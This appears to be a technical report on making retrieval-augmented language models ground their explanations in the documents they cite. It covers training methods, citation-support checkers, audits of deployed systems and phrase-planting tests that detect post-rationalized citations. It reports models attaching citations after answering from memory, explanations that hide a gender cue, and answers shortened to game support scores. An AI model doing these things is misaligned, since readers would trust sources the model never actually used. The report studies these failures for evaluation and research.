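# Training retrieval-augmented language models to prefer explanations grounded in their source documents

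## How retrieval-augmented systems answer, and three tests of an explanation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model, which then answers. Without these documents, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, which stops at a certain date, contains mistakes, and leaves out anything private, such as a client's files. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), RAG has since become the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters do not hold.

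Many RAG systems also justify their answers, such as with a citation after each sentence or a written trace of the reasoning that led to the answer. The word *explanation* covers both here. An explanation can be based on the right documents, but it can also come from the model's memory, a guess or a document that is wrong, and the text may look the same in every case. To find out whether training can make a model favour explanations based on the right documents, researchers have to be able to tell these cases apart, and that depends on how the system produces the answer.

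### From question to cited answer

Take an invented question: in what year did a certain bridge open? The true answer is 1932.

Before a retrieval-augmented system can answer questions, its builders split the document collection into chunks, often of about a hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and index them. For each question, a retriever searches the index and ranks the chunks. A *sparse* retriever such as BM25 ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. A *dense* retriever uses a neural network to convert the question and each chunk into lists of numbers and compares them, so it can match paraphrases. Many systems run both and merge the rankings. A slower model, the reranker, may then reorder the top candidates. The system adds the best few chunks, called *passages*, to the language model's input along with the question, and the language model, called the *generator*,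 writes an answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a typical configuration in which BM25 retrieved 30 chunks of Wikipedia per question, a reranker reordered them, and the top five went to the generator.

For the bridge, suppose three passages arrive:

- Passage 1, an engineering record, gives the opening year as 1932.
- Passage 2 names the bridge and contains no date.
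- Passage 3, a travel page, wrongly gives 1923.

Passage 1 is the *supporting passage*, because it contains the evidence needed to answer the question. The other two are *distractors*, which are retrieved passages that lack that evidence. Passage 3 is the more dangerous distractor because it contains something that looks exactly like an answer. Retrievers score how well a chunk matches the question, and a travel page about the bridge's opening matches very well, so the retriever is unlikely to rank it low.

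The generator can also draw on its *parametric knowledge*, the information its weights absorbed in training, which may include facts about a well-known bridge. A prompt can tell the model to ignore this knowledge. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, instructed their models to use only the numbered passages and to reply "I don't know" when the passages fell short. But the model cannot switch off its memory while it uses the passages, because the same weights store the memories and process the passages. If it writes "1932", the digits don't show whether the date came from passage 1, from memory, or from both.

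Retrieval-augmented systems add citations in different ways, and the method affects how much a citation can reveal about what the model used. Wallat and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system. The first writes an answer and then looks for evidence. The second reads the passages, writes an answer without citations, and then searches separately for sources to attach. The third writes the answer and its citations together. In the first two, the citation cannot record what the model used, because the answer already existed when the citation was added. The third might produce an accurate record, but this is not guaranteed.

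### Search agents

In the simplest arrangement, all these steps run once, in a fixed order. This one-shot retrieval is predictable and takes little compute, but as Tang and colleagues point out, it cannot recover from a bad first query, and the generator has no way to get more evidence. If the search for the bridge returns only passages 2 and 3, the model has to answer from those or from memory.

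In a *search agent*, the model decides when to search and what to search for. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version. The model writes out its reasoning, and if it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two marker tokens. When the program detects the closing marker, it pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the results into the text between another pair of markers. The model then continues from the results and either searches again or writes a final answer. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a fixed limit on the number of actions.

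Tang and colleagues call a system agentic if it chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop. A pipeline that searches five times on a schedule does not qualify. According to *Search-E1* (2026), early systems retrieved before generating or used prompts to make a model alternate between reasoning and searching, while more recent work trains the model to decide when and how to search.

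An agent's trace gives more detail than a bracketed number because it shows each query and result in order, but it is not a record of what caused the answer. An agent that would have answered 1932 without searching can still run a search, quote passage 1 and give the same date. The agent's wording also affects the evidence it retrieves, since a query containing "1923" will tend to return the travel page.

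### Three ways to train the generator

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, is the simplest method. Developers collect example inputs with good responses, and training raises the probability of each token of the good response given everything before it. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes it, every token in the example gets the same weight, and developers judge quality only by choosing the examples. In one variant, they sample several answers from the model and train it on the correct ones. For RAG, an example would be a question, its passages and a well-cited answer. The weakness here is that if an example ends "1932" with a citation of passage 1, a model that remembers the date can learn to write that text without reading the passage.

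Preference training uses comparisons. For each input $x$, someone or something marks one response as better ($y_w$) and another as worse ($y_l$). In the older recipe, developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons, so that the probability of preferring $y_w$ depends on the difference between the two scores, and then train the language model to earn a high score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It maximizes the log of

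$$\sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. In words: make the better response more likely than it used to be, relative to the worse one. A developer who wants grounding can pair a well-supported explanation with a badly supported one. Everything then depends on whether whoever labels the pairs can tell which is which.

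Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own responses and scores them. One complete sampled response is a *rollout*; for a search agent it includes every query and every result. The score is the reward, and an *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right. Jin and colleagues, for instance, check whether the final answer exactly matches a reference answer. A raw score says little by itself, because a right answer to an easy question deserves less credit than a right answer to a hard one. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its estimate from the model's other attempts at the same question. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives rollout $i$ the *advantage*

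$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. To keep each update small, training clips the credit the model can gain by changing a probability in one step and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 rollouts for each of the 32 questions in a training step when training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that showed how much outcome rewards could achieve.

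Suppose the model produces four rollouts for the bridge question, and three give the right answer, 1932, while one gives 1923. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each 1932 rollout gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or 0.58, and the 1923 rollout gets −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so if one of the three right answers includes a bad citation, training reinforces the citation along with the date.

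This arithmetic affects any reward built on it in two ways. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *RePO* (2025) associates this problem with tasks that are too easy or too hard and with models whose outputs have become too alike. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare outcomes. With 15 right answers and one wrong one, the wrong rollout gets an advantage of −3.87, though its reward is less than one point below the mean. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Dr. GRPO, a later variant that drops the division because it biases training.

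A search agent's rollouts include search results, which the model did not write. Jin and colleagues therefore leave the retrieved tokens out of the calculation, so that training changes how the model searches and reasons without pushing it to predict the wording of web pages.

### Support, reliance and source correctness

The bridge question makes it possible to separate three things that people tend to run together when they call an answer "grounded".

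*Support* means that the passage, on its own, backs the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test from Rashkin and colleagues, which puts "According to this source" in front of the claim and checks whether a person accepts the sentence. "According to passage 1, the bridge opened in 1932" passes. "According to passage 2, the bridge opened in 1932" fails, although the claim is true, and "According to passage 3, the bridge opened in 1923" passes, although the claim is false. In practice, classifiers or other language models usually do this scoring.

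*Reliance* means that the passage causally affected what the model wrote. Reading the answer and the passage cannot show whether it did, because reliance depends on how the model produced the answer.

*Source correctness* means that the passage's statement on the point is true and applies to the question. An accurate record of a different bridge with the same name would fail because it doesn't apply.

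From here on, an explanation is *grounded* when the passages it cites support it and the model relied on them to write it. The definition does not require those passages to be correct, which is a separate test. The table gives the most important combinations of test results.

| Answer and citation | How the model got there | Support | Reliance | Source correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
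| 1932, cited to passage 1 | Read it in passage 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1932, cited to passage 1 | Remembered it, then attached a citation | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1932, cited to passage 2 | Remembered it, then attached a citation | No | No | No date to assess |
| 1923, cited to passage 3 | Read it in passage 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1923, cited to passage 1 | Misread passage 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

The two answers from memory are cases of *post-rationalization*, in which the model produces the answer from memory and then attaches a citation that seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues illustrate it with the question of Germany's capital. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night-life. A model that already knows the answer may cite either, because both mention Berlin. If it cites the document that names the capital, its output is identical to that of a model that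 used the document. Likewise, when the model remembers 1932 and cites passage 1, its output is identical to that of a model that took the date from the passage.

The wrong answers fail in different ways. The 1923 taken from the travel page is fully grounded and would satisfy any grounding reward, but the source is wrong. For the 1923 cited to passage 1, the model used the right document but swapped two digits. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for tracing statements back to parts of the input, uses misreading to show why the tests need separating. When a model has misread its source, a search for supporting passages may find nothing, but a search for the passage that led to the statement finds the misread one, which someone needs to see to correct the error.

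Wallat and colleagues have given the most explicit definition. Let $A$ be the set of documents that the model retrieved, $s$ a statement that it generated, and $a_j$ a document that it cites for $s$. The citation $(s, a_j)$ is faithful if

1. $a_j$ is in $A$,
2. $a_j$ supports $s$, and
3. $a_j$ causally affects $s$.

The first condition rules out invented references. The other two are support and reliance, so a citation that is faithful in this sense is a small grounded explanation. The travel-page answer meets all three conditions.

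Causal effect is the hard part, and Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract. They derive two more concrete requirements from it. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the statement should change or the model should reach it another way, for example from another document or from memory. And adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. The first requirement is awkward because it lets the model reach the same statement another way. If someone deletes passage 1, a model that also remembers the date may still answer 1932, whether or not it had used the passage before. When a passage and the model's memory agree, we cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model relied on the passage.

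People who build citation checks have given less attention to source correctness. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) observes that existing frameworks for verifying citations judge only the link between answer and source, not whether the source suits the user's query. Evaluations that score several layers can also miss source correctness. *ProvenAI* (2026) checks separately whether the answer matches a reference, whether the cited titles match the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. That is close to the division used here, but checking the answer doesn't establish whether the source is right, because a model can ignore a false passage and answer correctly from memory, or misread a true one and answer wrongly.

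Papers in this literature use terms inconsistently, especially "faithfulness". *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses "faithfulness gap" for cases where an answer is correct but its citations do not support its claims, which is a failure of support. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure faithfulness by comparing the factors that a model's explanation implies were influential with those that actually were, which is a test of reliance. Wallat and colleagues call support "correctness" and reserve "faithfulness" for citations that also meet the causal condition. A model with a high faithfulness score may therefore have passed either test. Worledge and colleagues call support "corroborative" attribution and causal influence "contributive" attribution. They mainly had training documents in mind as contributing sources, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied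 both terms to passages in the prompt. This report uses "support" and "reliance", whatever terms the cited papers use.

### Does a reader need more than support?

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it a critical and unverified assumption that the documents a model cites influenced what it wrote. One could argue that this matters only to researchers and engineers, and that a citation only needs to give readers a correct source that supports the claim. Someone who wants to know when the bridge opened can look at passage 1 and see 1932. That passage, an engineering record, is equally good evidence even if the model could have given the date without it. People often cite this way too. A historian may write down a date from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody thinks the footnote is dishonest.

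This seems right for the bridge, and it holds wherever a reader can check the passage quickly and the check settles the matter. Worledge and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by looking at use cases. In their account, people need corroborating sources to confirm that a statement is true, and contributing sources to find out why a model produced a false one. Some work, such as drafting legal documents, needs both.

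This objection is weaker when answers are harder to check. Wallat and colleagues point to legal research and medical question answering, where the documents are complex and judging whether one supports a conclusion requires a nuanced understanding of it. A patient who reads that a treatment is safe, with a citation to a forty-page trial report, will probably not work through the report. The citation still reassures the patient because it suggests that the system drew its conclusion from the report. If the system instead produced the conclusion from memory and found the report afterwards, the patient's trust rests on a false belief about how the system reached its answer.

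An explanation can be supported by the source text and still omit a cause of the answer, as an experiment by Matton and colleagues shows. They asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a line about personality and skills. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited traits, skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. A reader who checked the explanations against the candidates' descriptions could have found the cited traits there without learning that gender affected the choice. The experiment did not involve retrieval, but explanations grounded in retrieved documents can have the same gap.

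Even a reader who checks a citation can be misled. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of a model's answer into an unrelated passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model moved its citation there. They argue that a reader who opens the passage will find the claim's wording and be reassured. That may be slightly overstated, since four words out of context would not satisfy a careful reader, but they could plausibly reassure a hurried one who searches the page for a familiar phrase. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

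Reliance also matters for easy facts, because developers attach a document collection to a model largely so that they can update the collection without retraining the model. Suppose the archive discovers an error and corrects the engineering record to 1933. A model that answers from passage 1 will change its answer, while a model that has been answering from memory may go on writing 1932 and citing the corrected record. A support check would catch the mismatch after the correction, but before it both models would have had a perfect score, so the score could not have shown which model would change its answer.

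So reliance is worth testing for, but it is not enough by itself. The model that misread passage 1 relied on that passage, and the model that took 1923 from the travel page relied on passage 3. A reward for reliance alone would reinforce the wrong date in both cases.

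## Checking whether a passage supports a claim

Support is the easiest of the three tests to automate. A checker needs only the answer and the passages it cites, so outsiders can test a system without access to its model. Developers also use support scores as training rewards, so training can reinforce the checker's mistakes.

### From an answer to a score

A program first splits the answer into claims. The simplest method treats each sentence as one claim, but "The bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry" contains two, and a passage might support only one. The program then gives each claim and its cited passages to a checker. Some checkers are *entailment models*, classifiers trained on labelled pairs of texts to decide whether the first implies the second. Others are *judge models*, general-purpose language models prompted to judge whether the passages support the claim.

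*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) applies this procedure to reports that research agents wrote from web searches. A parser extracts each sentence with its citation. If one citation follows several uncited sentences, the parser assigns it to all of them. The program then downloads the cited page, and a judge model scores the claim 1 if the page supports the claim's facts or is consistent with them, and 0 if the page contradicts or omits them or the judge is uncertain.

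The standard behind such checks comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who called the property attribution to identified sources. Their "According to this source" test relied on human raters. In 2023 Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark that scores answers and citations together and uses an entailment model instead of human raters. Its *citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and its *citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their statements.

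Let the answer contain statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and let $C_i$ be the set of passages cited for $s_i$. Write $\phi(P, s) = 1$ if the checker finds that the passages in $P$, read together, support $s$, and 0 otherwise. A statement without citations gets 0. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(C_i, s_i), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{c \in C_i} u_i(c)}{\sum_i |C_i|}$$

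where $u_i(c)$ is 1 if the citation is useful and 0 if it is not. A citation is useful if $C_i$ as a whole supports the statement and, in addition, either $c$ supports it alone or the other citations fail to support it without $c$.

Suppose passage 2, the one without a date, says that the bridge replaced a ferry, which made its last crossing on the day the bridge opened. The model writes four sentences:

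| Sentence | Cites passages | Supported? | Useful citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | 1 and 2 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It replaced a ferry. | 2 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The ferry made its last crossing in 1932. | 1 and 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The bridge was then the longest in the country. | 1 | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and precision is 4/6, or 0.67. In the first sentence, passage 2 is unnecessary because passage 1 gives the date by itself. The third sentence needs both passages to support it, so both citations count.

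A model can raise these scores by writing less. If it drops the last sentence, recall becomes 1. If it writes only "It replaced a ferry" and cites passage 2, both scores are perfect, even though the question did not ask about a ferry. To guard against this, Google's benchmark for grounding uses judge models to disqualify responses that do not properly address the request (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the response says that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges.

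### How often the checkers are right

The FACTS Grounding test uses language models to judge whether responses are grounded in a document. Each model being tested gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that it must answer from the document alone. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs grounding. To choose the judges, Cheng and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which the raters had found grounded. They selected Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which scored about 65 out of 100 on macro-F1. F1 combines two rates for a given verdict: how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict, and how many of the cases that deserve it the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "grounded" and "not grounded", so a judge cannot score well by ignoring the rarer verdict.

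Plain accuracy would have favoured a much worse judge. The counts below follow from the precision and recall figures that Cheng and colleagues published.

| Judge | Accuracy | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses rejected (of 252) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve everything | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older prompt | 81% | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, newer prompt | 76% | 33 | 42 |
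| GPT-5, newer prompt | 72% | 46 | 69 |

Both selected judges are less accurate than a rule that approves everything, but they are still better choices because the check is meant to find ungrounded responses, and that rule would find none. GPT-5 still missed about a third of the ungrounded responses and rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

These error rates affect how to interpret the leaderboard, which averages the two judges' scores. According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score in December 2025, at 74.2%, and GPT-5.2 led by March 2026, with 76.17%. If the judges rejected good responses at the same rate on the leaderboard as they did in the comparison with human raters, a model that never wrote an ungrounded claim would score about 78%. That is a rough estimate from a small sample, and newer models may write responses that are easier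 to judge. But it suggests that much of the gap between the top scores and 100% could come from the judges' errors.

Judges can also agree with people on average while disagreeing about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes a policy assistant for students, GPT-5.4 gave answers a mean groundedness score of 1.67 on a scale from 0 to 2, and human raters gave 1.63. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.40 (1 is perfect agreement). A matching average may be good enough for comparing two systems, but disagreements on individual answers matter more in training, where each response earns its own reward.

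Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted one contradiction in the source passages for each question and had GPT, Grok and Gemini models answer from the altered passages. The same models then judged the answers against the original passages, so there was a known error to look for. People who reviewed the judges' apparent false alarms confirmed none of them. In each case, the judge had spotted a different error, someone had mislabelled whether the answer contained the planted one, or the case was unclear.

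People also disagree with each other about whether a source supports a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026), two annotators labeled the same 49 claims and agreed on 88% of them. The study used three judge models to check 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. On two samples of about a hundred claims, the judges agreed with the human labels between 80% and 95% of the time. But the share of claims they marked as unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on how strict the judge was, so a support rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

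### Where checkers go wrong

A checker that reads one source at a time can wrongly reject a claim that needs several passages to support it. Onweller and colleagues score each claim against each cited page separately. Under that rule, the sentence about the ferry's last crossing would fail against passage 1 and against passage 2, though the two together prove it. ALCE's recall avoids this problem by joining the passages first, but the checker then has to combine facts across a longer text.

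Paraphrase is harder to assess. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found that judges were more likely to mark a claim as unsupported when it shared less vocabulary with the video. This may be because a model departs from the source's wording when it adds its own details, and unverifiable details were among the most common failures. But the judges may also be harsher on a faithful paraphrase than on a near-copy, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. If judges do have this bias, a reward based on their verdicts would teach a model to copy.

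Omitted qualifications probably account for much of the difference in strictness. If the engineering record says that the bridge opened in 1932 to pedestrians only, a lenient judge would accept the claim "The bridge opened in 1932" and a strict one would call it overstated. GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three judges in the video study, flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to borderline cases of overstatement. The omission hardly matters in the bridge example, but it does matter when a claim shortens "safe for most adults" to "safe".

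Very short answers cause a more basic problem. A bare "1932" makes no claim, so an entailment model trained on full sentences may classify it almost arbitrarily. The usual remedy is to combine the question and answer into a sentence before checking. "It replaced a ferry" has a milder version of the problem, since the checker has to identify what "it" refers to. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave their judges the surrounding text to resolve such references and dropped all claims shorter than 60 characters, which makes the check cleaner but leaves short claims untested.

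### An experiment with textbook explanations

These difficulties grow when the answer is an explanation, because explanations contain background, definitions and examples that go beyond the question. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, studied this in programming education. They took 90 popular programming questions from Stack Overflow and three textbooks, on Java, Python and the less common language Pharo. Six models, all now old and including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, answered each question with and without passages from the relevant textbook. When passages were provided, the prompt required a page reference for every statement.

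Without retrieval, the answers were generally correct, but the median share of an explanation's clauses that matched the textbook was 0%. With ordinary RAG, the median ranged from 22% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-3.5-turbo. In one case, GPT-4o recommended reading a file with a tool called UTF8TextConverter, which does not appear in the Pharo textbook.

The models do add such material, but the percentages don't directly measure whether the textbook supports it. Sovrano and Bacchelli broke each explanation into clauses, compared them with the textbook's clauses as a dense retriever would, and counted a clause as adherent if its similarity to some clause in the textbook was at least 0.7. A sound inference from two textbook sentences, or a new code example that correctly applies a rule, could fail this test. Conversely, "The bridge opened in 1923" could pass when the source says "The bridge opened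 in 1932", because the two sentences are probably very similar by this measure. The results also depend on the threshold. At 0.9 almost nothing counted as adherent, and well below two-thirds a clause could pass just by mentioning a subject from the book. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the models added a lot of material than of exactly how much of it lacked support.

The explanation for the additions draws on the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who treated explaining as answering questions, including ones the listener has not asked. Someone who asks "What is dependency injection?" also needs to know what a dependency is and why one would inject it. Ordinary RAG retrieves passages only for the question as written, so the model fills in the rest from memory.

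Their remedy, chain-of-illocution prompting, retrieves evidence for the unasked questions as well:

1. Before any user asks anything, a language model reads each textbook paragraph and writes the questions it answers. The Java book alone produced 40,737.
2. When a user's question arrives, the system finds the 25 most similar questions in this bank and adds some of the form "What is X?" for terms in the user's question.
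3. It searches the textbook for passages that answer each candidate, drops candidates without any, and keeps the five with the best matches.
4. The generator receives the original question, the five extra ones and the passages for all of them.

Adherence was 34% higher on average than with ordinary RAG. Llama 3 8B, the smallest Llama model tested, improved most, from a median of 33% to 55%, but GPT-4o's gain was not statistically significant. Explanations stayed about the same length and contained one or two more adherent clauses. In a user study, 165 participants rated the new explanations no worse than ordinary RAG's on satisfaction, relevance or perceived correctness, but saw them without the page references.

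Some apparent failures to follow sources are retrieval problems, which developers can reduce without training. The rest varied with the model, and stricter adherence could also cause errors. For a question about the Pharo message `yourself`, the search missed the textbook's brief mention of it. The smaller models, which followed the passages more closely, wrongly answered that the message did not exist. The larger ones usually avoided the mistake by answering from memory. A reward for adherence would have favoured the smaller models' behaviour in this case.

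### Citations in deployed systems

In April 2026 the startup Oumi published an audit of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. According to *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi ran searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. It captured each overview and the fragments of web pages that the overview cited. GPT-5 then judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own checker judged whether the fragments supported each claim.

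Of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3, about 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and supported on every claim. Across all overviews, 67% of individual claims were supported. On 158 questions for which Oumi also had overviews from the older Gemini 2, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94% with the newer model, while the share that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The comparison is small, but it shows that a system can become more accurate while its citations get worse.

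The 39% figure may be a low estimate, because Oumi checked claims against the cited fragments, while a reader who follows the link sees the whole page, which may contain the missing support. Webb also acknowledges that Google may give Gemini more text than the fragments. The hand check of the support judge covered only 25 overviews, and Oumi sells tools for building such judges. In the New York Times article that the Miami Herald carried as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. That objection is fair for the overall rates but weaker for the comparison between the two Gemini models, which used the same questions.

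One example from the article closely resembles the bridge example. The overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the overview's three sources, a Facebook page gave no date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both 1986 and 1987. Either year could have passed a support check against the Wikipedia page.

Other audits have produced different rates. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across answer engines and research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with a range of 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system reached 65% for citation quality. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, frontier models nearly always cited working links, and more than 80% of their citations led to relevant pages, but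 those pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The tests use different questions, judges and rules for splitting claims, so comparing rates across them is not a sound way to rank systems.

Onweller and colleagues also raised the limit on an agent's searching from 2 tool calls to 150. GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, though the links still worked and the pages stayed relevant. They attribute the fall to models confusing facts when they have too many pages to combine. Part of the fall might also come from scoring one page at a time, because a model that has read more pages may write more sentences that draw on several of them.

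### How citations affect trust

Readers could in principle catch these failures themselves. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how 303 people respond to citations. Each participant typed in ten of their own questions, read short answers from ChatGPT and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. For some participants, the cited pages were ones a search engine had found for the answer, while for others they were drawn at random from the results for other people's questions.

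Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but did not trust answers with five citations more than answers with one. Even random citations increased trust, although less than valid ones did.

Participants trusted answers less when they checked the citations, which meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. They did so for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. Because the researchers did not control who checked, the result doesn't show that checking reduced trust by exposing bad citations. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result. Answers with random citations that people had checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The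 low rate of checking matters more for system design, because if readers look at citations for only one answer in ten and rarely read the cited page, someone else has to verify that the sources support the answers.

### What a perfect support score leaves open

Even a perfect checker would leave some errors in an answer. If the first sentence of the four-sentence answer above were changed to "The bridge opened in 1923", citing only the travel page, recall would stay at 0.75 and precision would rise from 0.67 to 0.80. But the date would be wrong, and the first sentence would contradict the third. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source.

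A perfect score does not rule out post-rationalization either. To detect post-rationalization, researchers have to change what the model reads and check whether its answer changes.

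## Checking whether the model relied on the passage it cites

A date the model learned in training looks the same in the answer as one it read in an engineering record, so the answer alone can't show whether the model relied on the passage. Researchers test this by adding text to the passages, deleting passages or replacing a fact, then running the model again and comparing the answers.

### Planting a phrase in another passage

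To test whether a model used the passage it cites, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words of its answer into an irrelevant passage. The citation should not move if the model cited a passage because it used that passage, but it may well move if the model wrote the answer first and then looked for matching words.

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG, on questions from the dataset Natural Questions. The test had four steps:

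1. The model answers from five Wikipedia passages and marks the words that each citation covers, typically a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The researchers copy one of these phrases to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

| Where the phrase went | Share of cases in which the model cited that passage |
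| --- | --- |
| A random passage, added to the input | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The second answer repeated the phrase from the first in 63% to 70% of cases, and the 12% is 116 of the 936 answers that repeated it. Wallat and colleagues conjecture from these results that post-rationalization is common. They also point out that the test assumes an irrelevant insertion does not change how the model reaches the answer, which they did not verify.

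### The missing control

The model might have cited some of these passages without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control in which the model sees the same input minus the phrase. The effect of planting is the difference:

$$P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{phrase planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no phrase})$$

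Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence. The phrase was the four consecutive words of the claim with the most characters. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the same input produced the same answer. For their main measure, they find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original claim and check whether that sentence cites the altered passage. A looser measure counts a citation of the passage anywhere in the answer.

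For two of the three placements, the design fixes the control rate in advance. Suppose an answer reads "The bridge opened in 1932 [1]. It replaced a ferry [2]." and the input also includes a passage 3, which the answer does not cite. Khan and Bhuyan append "bridge opened in 1932" to passage 3. For the control, they delete those four words, which restores the original input, so the model repeats its original answer. They chose passage 3 because that answer did not cite it, so the control rate has to be 0. They confirmed this in their records, apart from six cases in which an answer contained the same sentence twice.

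Now suppose they plant the phrase in passage 2 and use the loose measure. The control answer is again the original one, which cites passage 2 for the ferry, so the control rate is 100% whatever the model does with planted phrases. On Natural Questions, the model cited such passages in 58 of 69 cases with the phrase and in 69 of 69 without it. Someone who saw only the first number would report a post-rationalization rate of 84%, even though planting the phrase made these citations less common. The strict measure avoids this problem and gave rates of 11% to 20% for this placement across four datasets. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for passages already cited has no such control, so it may include citations that the model would have given anyway.

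Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control for random passages, because models might cite a new passage just because it had been swapped in. Models cited the new passage in only 17 of 7,625 control cases.

The main results are for retrieved passages that the answer had not cited:

| Dataset | Claims whose citation moved | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
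| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

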